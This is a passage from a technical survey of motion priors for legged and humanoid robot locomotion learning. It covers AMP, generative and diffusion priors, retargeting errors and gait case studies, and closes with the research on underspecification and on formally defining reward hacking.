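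Policies trained with the motion prior used 21 to 32% less energy than those trained with the hand-written terms. Escontrela and colleagues think this is probably because evolution has made dogs' movements efficient. But the hand-written reward has a very light torque penalty, and they did not report whether a heavier one would close the gap. They also did not train with recordings of a wasteful gait, which would have tested their explanation more directly. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a few seconds of recorded motion can replace 13 hand-written terms on this robot, with some loss of speed.

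The robot also changed gait with speed. It paced, moving the legs on each side together, at a commanded 0.8 metres a second and trotted at 1.7. When the command jumped from 1 to 2 metres a second, it went from a pace to a canter, with all four feet briefly off the ground. The robots that Fu, Kumar, Malik and Pathak trained in 2021 changed gait to save energy, but the reward here has no energy term, so these changes may have another cause. The recorded states include the speed of the trunk, so the discriminator can learn that the recorded dog paced at low speeds and cantered at high ones. A pace at 2 metres a second would then score as unnatural.

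On the real A1, the policy followed smoothly varying speed and turning commands and navigated a course with sharp turns, although the motion clips contain no movement at those exact speeds. This would have been harder for a tracker tied to the clips. However, the energy comparison was done only in simulation, and the evidence for natural movement on the real robot is limited to videos and single runs.

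### Generating the motion for a humanoid to follow

Later work applied motion priors to humanoids, sometimes without a discriminator. In *Natural Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Generative Motion Prior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that the discriminator's reward is a single number that does not show which part of the body is wrong, and that it changes throughout training. They replaced the discriminator with a network that generates the next pose for the robot to follow.

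The robot, NAVIAI, is 1.65 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms. The policy controls 21 of its 41 joints: six in each leg, four in each arm and one at the waist. The data consists of 37 recordings of people walking, standing, turning and changing speed, which total 47,700 poses, or about 16 minutes. Adding a mirrored copy of each recording removes any left-right bias in the data.

Retargeting chooses robot poses in which the upper arms, forearms, thighs and shins point in the same directions as the person's. It also penalizes abrupt changes in joint speed, and any foot that floats or moves when it should be still on the ground. Without the foot penalty, the feet in the reference motion could slide, and the reward would favour a robot whose feet did the same.

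The generator then learns in two stages:

1. One network, the encoder, compresses each change from one pose to the next into 32 numbers. Another, the decoder, reconstructs the next pose from the current pose and those numbers. Training keeps the numbers close to a bell curve, so that random draws from the curve later give plausible poses.
2. Random draws would make the reference speed up or slow down unpredictably. A third network therefore learns to choose the 32 numbers that produce a commanded speed.

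Both parts stay fixed while the policy trains. The generator predicts the next pose, then uses that pose to predict the one after, and so on. The policy receives the predicted pose as an input and earns a style reward for matching it:

$$r^S = \exp\left(-0.7\,\lVert q - q_{\text{ref}}\rVert\right) + \exp\left(-0.7\,\lVert p - p_{\text{ref}}\rVert\right)$$

where $q$ is the list of joint angles, $p$ is the positions of points such as the wrists and ankles relative to the trunk, and "ref" marks the generator's prediction. One joint that is off by a radian halves the first term, compared with a drop to 0.135 for DeepMimic's pose term. But small errors cost more here: 0.1 radians lowers the term to 0.93, against 0.98 in DeepMimic.

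In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two controllers trained without recordings (SaW and PBRS), the same two controllers with AMP added, and HumanMimic, another adversarial method. Two measures compare the robot's joint angles with the retargeted recordings: the Fréchet distance compares the overall distribution of poses, and dynamic time warping aligns the motions in time and adds up the remaining differences. The last column is the reward for following the commanded speed.

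| Method | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Time-aligned difference (lower is better) | Speed reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaW | 4.09 | 1,532 | 2.50 |
| SaW with AMP | 2.71 | 1,675 | 2.31 |
| PBRS | 3.12 | 1,555 | 2.59 |
| PBRS with AMP | 2.09 | 1,513 | 2.30 |
| HumanMimic | 2.70 | 1,617 | 2.36 |
| Generative motion prior | 0.93 | 969 | 2.45 |

Adding AMP reduced the Fréchet distance by about a third for both controllers. But it worsened SaW's time-aligned difference by 9% and improved PBRS's by only 3%, so the evidence that AMP made this robot more humanlike is mixed. It also lowered the speed reward by 8% for SaW and 11% for PBRS, in line with the A1's slower movement.

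The generated motion gave the best result on both measures of naturalness. Both measures are biased toward it, because its reward uses almost the same distances as they do and its generator learned from the same recordings. For the AMP policies, only the discriminator's score rewarded matching the recordings.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their system without the generator. The Fréchet distance rose from 0.93 to 2.74, but the speed reward hardly changed, rising from 2.45 to 2.48. The natural gait therefore earned only about 1% less speed reward, which fits an underdetermined objective much better than reward hacking. They don't report the spread between seeds, so even the 1% difference in speed reward may be due to chance.

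In the simulated comparison, the controller without recordings walked with bent knees, and AMP straightened them somewhat. Zhang and colleagues provide photographs of the real NAVIAI and judge that its walk closely resembles a person's. They report no measurements of the competing methods on the robot, so the claim of more natural movement in the real world comes only from the developers.

### Blending recorded strides

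*PRIOR* (Han, He et al., 2026) uses a generator with no learned parts. Its humanoid, the ZERITH Z1, has to climb stairs and boxes, which it senses with a depth camera. Han, He and colleagues argue that adversarial training is even more unstable on difficult ground, where the robot has to depart from the recorded motion.

They recorded people standing and walking at several speeds, retargeted the motion, and cut one steady stride from each recording, usually the second or third, to avoid the start and the stop. For a commanded speed $u$ between two recorded speeds $u_l$ and $u_h$, the program blends the two strides:

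$$\alpha = \frac{u - u_l}{u_h - u_l}, \qquad \theta_d(\phi) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_l(\phi) + \alpha\,\theta_h(\phi)$$

Here $\phi$ is the phase of the stride, as in DeepMimic. The joint angles in the slower and faster strides are $\theta_l$ and $\theta_h$, and $\theta_d$ is the target angle. If the recorded speeds are 0.5 and 1 metre a second and the commanded speed is 0.8, then $\alpha$ is 0.6. If the knee angle at some phase is 0.40 radians in the slower stride and 0.60 in the faster one, the target is 0.52. The program blends the duration of the stride in the same way.

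Four reward terms encourage the robot to follow this gait. They cover joint angles, changes in joint angle, the ankles and the body's speed, and their combined weight is only 0.25, so the robot can still lift its feet higher on stairs. The policy controls only the 12 leg joints, so it cannot flail its arms or learn to swing them.

In simulation, the robot succeeded on every trial up and down stairs, on boxes and on flat ground. A version without the recorded reference gait did too, and reached a slightly higher average terrain difficulty (5.77 compared with 5.75), so the robot did not need that gait to cross the terrain.

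Han and colleagues credit the reference gait with smoother and more efficient movement. They write that policies without it tended to use unstable or rapidly oscillating motions, and they cite the average reward, which was 26.3 with the reference gait and 23.7 without it. But the version without the gait probably could not earn the four gait terms in the reward, which alone may explain its lower score. They do not report energy use or changes in command, which would test the claim. They also leave transfer to the physical Z1 to future work, so *PRIOR* does not yet show that the gait works on a real robot.

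### What Figure says about its walking controller

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (March 2025) describes the controller that the American company Figure built for its Figure 02 humanoid robot. Training rewards the robot for imitating reference trajectories of human walking, with heel strikes, toe-offs and arms that swing in time with the legs. Figure trained the policy on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties. On the real robot, a control loop measures and corrects the torque about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the motor model.

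Figure says that ten of its robots walked using the same network without individual adjustment. If so, this is good evidence that the policy tolerates differences between robots of one model. But Figure does not say how much human motion it used, and it does not report tracking errors, falls or a comparison with a policy trained without the reference trajectories. All of these claims come only from Figure.

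Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) says that System 0, a whole-body controller trained on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. That count covers control code, not reward terms, so training may still rely on hand-written penalties. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates for its demonstration and did not say how many attempts the video took.

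In October 2026, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, said that a Figure 03 had walked about 560 kilometres on a treadmill in nine days, taking 1.2 million steps, according to the Turkish broadcaster NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026). Those figures imply steps of about 47 centimetres and, if the robot never stopped, a speed of about 0.7 metres a second, which is a slow walk. A gait with violent impacts would be unlikely to last that long, so the test, if accurate, is some evidence about hardware wear. It is little evidence of how humanlike the walk was, and NTV gives no count of falls or repairs.

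Sleiman and colleagues, by contrast, published measurements from the real Atlas. For the walk, the joint error averaged about 0.06 radians but peaked at 0.49 radians, or 28 degrees. The largest error for the jog was 37 degrees. A small average error can therefore include brief, large departures from the recording.

### Hand-written terms alongside the prior

Escontrela and colleagues used no hand-written style terms with their prior, but most later systems keep some. The table lists what each system takes from reference motion and what its designers still write by hand.

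| Work | Robot | Source of the style reward | Hand-written terms kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues, 2022 | A1 | Discriminator | None |
| Miao and colleagues, 2025 | A1 | Discriminator | Several regularization terms |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | NAVIAI | Generated poses | 13 |
| Figure, 2025 | Figure 02 | Human walking trajectories | Power use and robustness |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | G1 | Recorded poses | Three penalties |
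| Sleiman and colleagues, 2026 | Atlas, G1, Spot | Recorded or animated poses | Penalties for abrupt commands, joint acceleration, and exceeding joint or torque limits |
| Han and colleagues, 2026 | Z1, in simulation | Blended strides | Foot placement, stability, smoothness and safety |

Miao and colleagues' prior itself depends on hand-written terms. They first trained the A1 on flat ground with those terms and no prior, then recorded the resulting policy's motion and used it as the discriminator's reference for training on stairs and slopes. This method needs no animal recordings, which is convenient for a robot with no close animal counterpart, but any oddness in the first gait will carry over to the rough ground.

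One reason to keep penalties is that a tracking reward or a discriminator that receives only poses and speeds cannot directly detect a motor close to its limit when the recordings contain no torques. Abrupt commands are also hard to detect, because the body's inertia smooths out much of their effect on the pose. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) describes a penalty on changes in action as the prevailing method for transferring policies to four-legged and humanoid robots. Filtering the commands is an alternative, but it makes the robot slower to respond to a push.

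A hand-written reward term can also work against the prior. Zhang and colleagues penalize joint angles that differ from a default standing pose, but their generator produces reference motions in which the knee bends at each step. The robot loses 0.1 points for a knee one radian from the default, and about 0.5 points in the joint-angle term alone for missing a reference angle by a radian, so it still earns more reward by following the generator. If the default-pose penalty were several times larger, the robot would learn to walk with stiffer legs.

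None of these studies tested whether humanoids still need these penalties once they have a prior. Zhang et al. and Han et al. removed the reference motion to measure its effect, but did not report a version with the reference motion and no penalties. Sleiman et al. tested their sampling method, supporting forces and choice of inputs, but not their penalties. Only Escontrela et al. used no such penalties, and their robot was small and four-legged.

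Designers still choose how strongly to apply the prior. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which put five gaits on a physical humanoid, recommends weakening or removing the prior for highly dynamic gaits. *DAMP* (2026), which also trains a humanoid with a discriminator, adjusts the balance between task and style rewards instead of keeping it fixed.

Motion priors have replaced the reward terms that describe how a gait should look more fully than they have replaced other terms. Liao and colleagues use three penalties that mostly protect the hardware and describe no particular gait. But Zhang and colleagues still reward long steps and ground contact, even though their generator already provides a complete walking motion.

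## Where motion priors fail, and newer kinds of prior

Many failures of motion priors come from the recordings. In the simplest case, the task needs a movement that no clip contains.

### Speeds that the clips do not cover

Peng and colleagues tested this on AMP's direction task, with target speeds between 1 and 5 metres a second. They kept the task and reward weights the same and changed only the clips. The task return runs from 0 to 1.

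| Clips | Number | Total length (s) | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 9 | 230 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 47 | 204 | 0.63 |
| Walking, jogging and running | 56 | 434 | 0.90 |

Each return is the average of three training runs, and the spread between runs was only 0.01. Without running clips, the humanoids missed the higher target speeds, and without walking clips, they could not slow down enough for the lower ones. The mixed set seems to combine the other two, since the clip counts and lengths add up, so it also holds twice as much motion. But the humanoids trained on each smaller set failed at the speeds that set lacked, which suggests that the cause was the range of speeds covered, not the amount of data.

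The same body could reach every speed when it had the right clips. With only walking clips, the prior gave running too little style reward, even though running was the natural gait.

The obvious remedy is to record more motion. Han and colleagues blend recorded strides, which fills the gaps between recorded speeds but does not extend the range. Their formula limits the blending factor to between 0 and 1, so for a command above the fastest recorded speed, it returns the fastest recorded stride.

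### When the task and the style disagree

A policy gains by leaving the recorded style when

$$w^G\,\Delta r^G > w^S\,\Delta r^S$$

where $w^G$ and $w^S$ are the weights on task and style, $\Delta r^G$ is the task reward it would gain and $\Delta r^S$ the style reward it would lose.

Take an invented humanoid with walking clips only, a top walking speed of 1.5 metres a second and a command to move at 3. Suppose the task reward is $\exp(-0.25\,(v^* - v)^2)$, with $v^*$ the commanded speed and $v$ the actual one. Walking then earns 0.57 for the task and, if it matches the clips well, 0.75 for style. Running at 3 metres a second earns 1 for the task but perhaps 0.10 for style. The total depends on the weights:

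| Task weight | Style weight | Total if it keeps walking | Total if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

At a command of 3 metres a second, the humanoid does better by running once the task weight passes 0.60. At 5 metres a second, walking earns a task reward of only 0.05, and the threshold falls to 0.41. With equal weights, the best policy would therefore walk at the slower command, but at the faster one it would run in a style no clip shows. No single weight produces the gait the designer prefers at every command.

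A high style weight can keep a robot from departing from its reference style even when doing so would improve its task performance. For their four-legged robot, Escontrela and colleagues weighted the task reward at 0.35 and the style reward at 0.65, so a gain in task reward has to be about 1.86 times the loss in style reward to offset it. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, no task gain can make up for a style loss above 0.54.

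The weights determine which behaviour scores best, but training may not find it. With equal weights, running scores best at 5 metres a second in the example, yet Peng and colleagues' walking-only humanoids did not run at any target speed. If their task reward had a similar shape, they were probably stuck in a local optimum, because the first clumsy running steps would have lost style reward without gaining much speed.

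Sometimes the style a designer asks for also makes the task harder, as the zombie walk did for dribbling. When Peng and colleagues had humanoids move to a target location, those with ordinary locomotion clips scored 0.63 and those with a zombie walk scored 0.50. Humanoids crossing stepping stones scored 0.43 with cartwheels and 0.56 with jumps, but the spread between runs for jumping was 0.12, so that gap may be chance.

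### Copying a few clips and ignoring the rest

Mode collapse means that a policy with many recordings to imitate reproduces only a few of them. Peng and colleagues list it among AMP's limitations and add that the ignored recordings may contain behaviour better suited to the task.

In theory AMP should discourage this. A policy that copies only a tenth of the recorded motion makes those movements ten times as often as the recordings do, so an ideal discriminator gives it a style reward of 1 − (10/11)² = 0.17 per step, compared with 0.75 for a policy that copies everything. It would give nearly 1 for a recorded movement that the policy almost never makes. But the policy has to make the movement to earn that reward, and random noise added to a walk almost never produces, for example, a cartwheel. A real discriminator is also less exact, so the penalty for repetition may be smaller.

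The ideal discriminator has an opposite fault, which is that it penalizes policies that specialize for good reason. Suppose 10% of the recorded motion is running, the rest is walking, and a task requires the humanoid to run half the time. Running is then five times as common in the policy's motion as in the recordings, so its style reward falls to 1 − (5/6)² = 0.31, while walking, now rarer than in the recordings, earns 0.87. Even a perfect copy of a recorded run would lose more than half of its style reward, only because the task requires running so often.

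Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control*, note that earlier adversarial methods still had difficulty covering all the recordings, even when they added a term to force diverse skills or told the discriminator which skill the policy should be performing. They instead start by training one network to track every clip, so no clip can be dropped unnoticed. They place a bottleneck between the clip and the motor commands, consisting of a list of numbered codes, typically tens to hundreds. An encoder picks the code that fits the next bit of motion, and a decoder turns that code and the body's current state into motor commands.

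A further network then learns which code tends to follow in a given state. If it only copied the recordings, it would copy their imbalance, and rare combinations of punches would hardly ever appear. Zhu and colleagues therefore retrain it with a curiosity reward that encourages it to cover all the clips evenly. For a new task, another policy chooses among the codes and receives a penalty for straying far from this network's choices.

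They tested the method on sword-and-shield fighting and on boxing between two characters, and report more realistic and diverse motion than earlier methods. The designer still has to write the task reward and set the strength of the penalty. The codes constrain the motion only indirectly, so the policy could still choose unusual sequences of codes and move unnaturally, as sometimes happened with the pretrained controllers that Peng and colleagues compared with AMP.

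The codes are an alternative to the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses motion into continuous numbers that follow a bell curve. If the VAE is only weakly constrained to follow the curve, it preserves the motion, but random draws may decode into nonsense. Strengthening the constraint makes random draws safe but blurs the motion. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) tries to avoid both this loss of detail and mode collapse by distilling a trained tracker into points on a sphere, with a discriminator that helps keep the arrangement of the points meaningful. The resulting prior covers a large set of combat recordings, but the paper leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

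### Faults that retargeting adds

Retargeting a clip to a robot can introduce errors, such as a standing foot that slides. Suppose a robot's legs are 80% as long as the performer's, and the program copies the joint angles and the forward speed of 1 metre a second. While the performer's foot stands still, it moves backward relative to the pelvis at 1 metre a second. The robot's shorter leg moves its foot backward at only 0.8 metres a second, so in the converted clip the standing foot slides forward at 0.2 metres a second.

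AMP's discriminator could then learn to treat foot skating as normal and score a robot that plants its feet properly below one whose feet slip.

Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, measured how much such faults affect policies that track a clip. They took 21 motions from the public LAFAN1 collection, ranging from walks to dances and martial arts and lasting 5 seconds to 2 minutes. They compared four versions of each motion for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Two came from the widely used open programs PHC and ProtoMotions, one came from their own program, GMR, and one was published by Unitree. For every version they trained a policy with the BeyondMimic method and the same reward, then ran it 100 times in a second simulator. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached the end of the clip without its body straying too far from the reference in height or orientation.

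Fourteen of the motions succeeded in nearly every run, no matter which program had converted them. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for four of the others.

| Motion | PHC | ProtoMotions | GMR | Unitree | Fault in the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
| Dance 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Body sinks into the ground |
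| Run, stop and go | 74 | 26 | 100 | 100 | Legs pass through each other |
| Dance 5 | 100 | 100 | 51 | 100 | Waist angle jumps suddenly |

In one of the dances that PHC converted, the body sank 60 centimetres below the floor, which no policy can follow in a simulator with a solid floor. The difficulty was not the dance's length, since tracking succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts at a two-minute dance that PHC converted cleanly.

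Success rates also understate the damage, because a policy can reach the end of a bad clip by following it loosely. In the training simulator, the average error in body-part position was 248 millimetres for the PHC versions, 140 for ProtoMotions, 104 for GMR and 77 for Unitree's.

GMR's remedy is mostly scaling. It scales each body part by its own factor, so the legs and arms can shrink by different amounts, but it scales the pelvis's path by one uniform factor. Araújo and colleagues found this uniform scaling crucial for preventing sliding feet. In the example above, it would slow the pelvis to 0.8 metres a second and the foot would stand still. GMR then solves for the robot's pose in two steps. It first matches the orientations of the body parts and the positions of the hands and feet, then starts from that solution and adjusts the positions of all the parts.

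Twenty people also compared 5-second clips of the converted motion with the original. They judged GMR more faithful than the two other open programs, and Unitree's versions more faithful than GMR's, although GMR's and Unitree's were harder to tell apart.

These results come from simulations of one robot, using one collection of recordings, by a team promoting its own program. They show that bad conversions make tracking fail, but they don't directly show that policies learn the faults. A foot that skates slightly is physically possible, so a policy can copy it and still count as a success. Araújo and colleagues also did not test a discriminator. An adversarial prior would probably handle a few bad seconds better than tracking does, because its policy can avoid them, but no better when a fault runs through every clip.

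GMR still needs a person to match robot parts to human parts, choose the scale factors and sometimes adjust the weights for a difficult motion, as with the waist in Dance 5. A clip's starting pose also affects the success rate. Unitree's version of a turning motion succeeded 47% of the time when the robot started at the first frame and 100% when it started at frame 49, because the robot must move from its standing pose to the clip's pose at once.

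### Gaits that a prior may hold back

*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* argues that a prior helps some gaits and hinders others. Its robot, a pair of legs with 12 joints, learned to walk, goose-step, climb stairs, run and jump. The five gaits share the same network design, inputs and kinds of reward, but each has its own training settings and reward weights.

All five follow hand-written target angles. For the four repeating gaits these are sine waves at the hip and knee, with a cycle of 0.8 seconds for walking and 0.4 for running. The jump has a four-second sequence of squatting, taking off, flying, landing and standing. Three of the gaits also have an adversarial motion prior, which enters the reward as

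$$r = (1-\beta)\,\alpha\,r^S + \beta\,r^G$$

where $r^S$ is AMP's style reward, between 0 and 1, and $r^G$ contains all the other terms.

| Gait | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Most the prior can add per step | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Goose-stepping | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 97% |
| Stair climbing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 85% |
| Running | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96% |
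| Jumping | 0 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

The reasoning is that walking, goose-stepping and climbing repeat the same moderate movements, which recordings cover well. Running and jumping need large, fast movements that may not be in the recordings, so a discriminator would score them as unnatural and push the robot toward smaller, slower ones.

The paper's abstract states that this selective use beats a prior applied to all five gaits. The results, however, include no running or jumping policy with the prior and no walking policy without it. The closest comparison is between the training curves for goose-stepping with the prior and jumping without it, but the gaits differ too, so the curves cannot isolate the prior's effect. For running, the paper says only that a strong prior "would likely" produce a fast walk or a weak run.

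The success rates do not settle the question either, because running without the prior and walking with it had almost equal rates. The prior may also have had little influence where it was used. Unless the training code scales the other terms down, the speed-tracking term alone has a weight of 5 in walking, while the prior contributes at most 0.06.

A prior could well hold back a jump. But dropping it for running looks more like a response to missing data, and the paper cites a shortage of human recordings as one reason. Peng and colleagues' humanoid ran at about 4.5 metres a second under a full-strength prior because its clips included running. The choice of prior also saved the designers little work. The jump needed reward weights of 150 for reaching the right height and 120 for take-off speed, and goose-stepping needed separate reward terms for a straight leg, a lifted calf and a kick.

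### Frozen priors made from diffusion models

AMP's discriminator is trained alongside one policy to distinguish that policy's movements from the recordings. A new policy has different faults, which the old discriminator may score inaccurately, so in practice each task requires a new discriminator and access to all the recordings. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discriminator with a prior that is trained once and then stays fixed.

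Their prior is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Training takes a recorded piece of motion $x$, adds random noise $\epsilon$ and asks the network to work out what the noise was. The noisy motion is

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network never meets a simulated body at this stage. To score a policy, the program adds known noise to the simulated motion and lets the frozen network estimate it. The squared error of that estimate, $\lVert\hat\epsilon - \epsilon\rVert^2$, is small when the motion resembles the recordings, and a small error means a high style reward. The method is called score distillation sampling.

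One joint angle shows why the error measures naturalness. Suppose the angle is 0 in every recording, and the simulated body holds the joint at $x$. A perfect network assumes that the true angle is 0 and attributes the whole noisy value to noise. Its estimate is wrong by $x\sqrt{\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)}$, so the squared error is

$$\frac{\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,x^2$$

At light noise, with $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, an angle of 0.1 radians gives an error of 0.09 and an angle of 1 radian gives 9. At heavy noise, with $\bar\alpha = 0.1$, the same angles give 0.001 and 0.11. Light noise makes small faults easier to detect, and heavy noise still separates a bad pose from a worse one without producing enormous errors. Mu and colleagues give a related reason for adding noise. A network is unreliable on motion unlike its training data, and heavy noise makes strange motion look more like the noisy recordings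 it was trained on.

They trained one model on recordings in 100 styles. By giving it a style as an instruction, they could use it as a reward for that style, which gave them 100 style rewards without further training or use of the recordings. They also combined styles to create new ones not in the recordings. On a range of tasks with simulated humanoids, they report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods.

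Freezing the prior avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but it also removes the discriminator's ability to lower its score for a movement that the policy overuses. The frozen model gives a movement the same reward however often it occurs, so nothing in the formula stops a policy from repeating the easiest natural movement forever. If a policy finds an odd movement that the frozen model wrongly scores well, the model cannot learn to reject it. These risks follow from the design, and Mu and colleagues do not report seeing them. The designer still has to choose and convert the recordings and balance style against task, and any fault in the recordings affects every policy later trained with the prior.

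Diffusion models can also produce motor commands directly. *NaP-Control* (2026) describes earlier systems that train such a controller on stored data, then steer it toward a new goal at run time by making repeated small corrections at each decision. This makes control slow and sometimes unstable, and the controller is never trained on the new task. *NaP-Control* keeps the pretrained controller as a source of smooth, humanlike commands and learns to use it more efficiently. Someone still has to define the new task, and the pretrained controller limits which movements are easy to reach.

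### Weighting the clips by what the task needs

Both AMP and the frozen prior use the same recordings in every situation, so they reward a humanoid as much for walking as for sprinting, even when it should sprint. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the prior depend on context, such as the distance to a target or the path of an incoming ball.

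Their method learns a relevance score $R(c,x)$, between −1 and 1, for each pairing of a situation $c$ and a motion $x$. The signal comes from the policy's own attempts. When a motion turns out better than the value function expected, training raises the relevance of that motion to that situation. Since an unskilled policy may never produce the best motions, a second term favours recorded motions over the policy's own. The relevance scores then set how much each recording counts:

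$$w(c,x) = \frac{\exp(\kappa R(c,x))}{\text{average of } \exp(\kappa R(c,x')) \text{ over the recordings } x'}$$

where $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weights differ. If a distant target gives running a relevance of 0.8, walking 0.2 and turning 0, with one recording of each and $\kappa = 2$, the weights are 2.0, 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary discriminator trains as before. A small added network, which trains on the weighted recordings, adjusts its score to suit the situation.

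Mo and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: reaching a location, steering, following a path, dodging a ball and dribbling one. Adding it to AMP raised the task return on all five and shortened training on all but steering, where training time didn't change. Adding it to the frozen diffusion prior also helped on all five, but by less. The method still worked when they made the recordings severely unbalanced, which makes an ordinary prior drift toward the most common movement.

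These gains are in task return and training speed, which are weak evidence of how natural the gait looks. The method can give a rare running clip more weight, but it cannot supply a missing one. It also adds settings for the designer to choose, including the sharpness $\kappa$ and the strength of the added network.

### Learning how to weigh tracking errors

Trackers such as DeepMimic avoid mode collapse because a clip gives the target pose at every moment, but their rewards depend on hand-picked weights. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues, 2025) replaces these weights with a discriminator. At each moment the program subtracts the body's state from the clip's state, which gives a list of errors $\Delta$ in the position and rotation of the pelvis, the joints and their speeds. The discriminator learns to tell this list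 from a list of zeros, which perfect tracking would produce. The policy's reward has the same form as GAIL's, $-\log(1 - D(\Delta))$, where $D$ now estimates the probability that the list came from perfect tracking.

The list of zeros is the discriminator's only example of good motion, so the discriminator could score exactly zero error as 1 and everything else as 0, and the policy would learn nothing from its mistakes. A gradient penalty prevents this, as in AMP, but it applies at the policy's errors instead of at the recorded movements, because there is only one good example.

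As the policy reduces one kind of error, the discriminator relies more on the kinds that remain. DeepMimic's fixed weights limit how much reward the policy can lose through errors in joint speed. The discriminator's learned weighting has no such limit, and if the poses matched and only the speeds were wrong, it could use only the speeds to distinguish the policy's motion from the reference. That should make shaking easier to detect, though the experiments do not test shaking separately.

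In simulation, a humanoid and a model of Sony's EVAL robot learned acrobatic clips, and single policies learned larger sets of clips, including more than an hour of running, jumping, fighting and dancing. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues report quality comparable to that of the best hand-tuned trackers. Earlier work they cite instead keeps the objectives separate and gives each its own value function, but a person usually still has to state preferences among the objectives.

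The learned weighing removes DeepMimic's four weights and four multipliers, but the designer still chooses which quantities to compare and how strong the gradient penalty should be. Like any tracker, the policy still needs a clip to follow.

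## Gaits as an example of objectives that do not determine the intended behaviour

Several behaviours can score about equally well on the same objective, and the optimizer, the starting point and the simulator determine which one the robot learns. The gait experiments include an example of each. The G1 walked differently under PPO and FastTD3, recorded starting poses replaced a sideways skip with a more natural gait, and errors in simulated contact let a four-legged robot travel by vibrating its legs.

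Heess and colleagues contrast walking with video games, where the score already defines the goal. The right reward for walking is less clear, and they warn that hand-tuned rewards are brittle because a slight change can produce unexpected behaviour.

### Underspecified predictors

The same problem affects programs that only make predictions, such as those that diagnose a disease from an image. Engineers usually judge these programs by their accuracy on held-out data, which is similar to the training data but not used in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many programs with about the same held-out accuracy. Since the procedure selects only for accuracy, it returns an arbitrary one of them.

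"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" compares predictors that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The comparisons cover computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. In all four fields, predictors with the same held-out accuracy behaved differently in stress tests, which check a predictor under conditions that the held-out data does not cover.

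D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the wrong solution scores higher than the intended one. Their example of structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Ignoring the ink would have made the network less accurate on that data. In gait learning, structural failure corresponds to reward hacking, and underspecification corresponds to an objective that does not determine the gait.

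D'Amour and colleagues compare repeated runs to distinguish structural failures, which should appear in every run, from underspecification, which gives varied results. This test is less reliable for gaits. If limping earns more reward than an even gait, a left limp earns as much as a right limp, so some runs will produce one and some the other. Runs also vary when they get stuck in different local optima.

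Another difference is that an odd gait is visible during training, whereas the predictors look equally good until conditions change. Robot policies can also have faults that stay hidden until then. The TOCABI policies, for example, collapsed only when tested with added joint stiffness.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that training a predictor to have the right properties need not lower its held-out accuracy. Similarly, in the NAVIAI humanoid experiment, imitating human poses lowered the speed reward by only about 1%.

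### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward used in training. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the average returns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

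In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one return and lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving things out of a proxy is safe only if their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing included.

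A reward for speed does not measure how the arms move, how smooth the motion is or how even the steps are. Most designers care more about these than about an extra 0.04 metres a second, so a policy can hack the reward by sacrificing them for slightly more speed.

If a natural runner and a flailing one earn exactly the same return, however, the proxy fails to rank them but doesn't rank them wrongly. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if its only departure from the true reward is ties like this. An underdetermined objective whose only flaw is such ties would therefore not be hackable.

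Exact ties are rare, though, and a tiny gain in speed is enough to give the flailing runner the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score.

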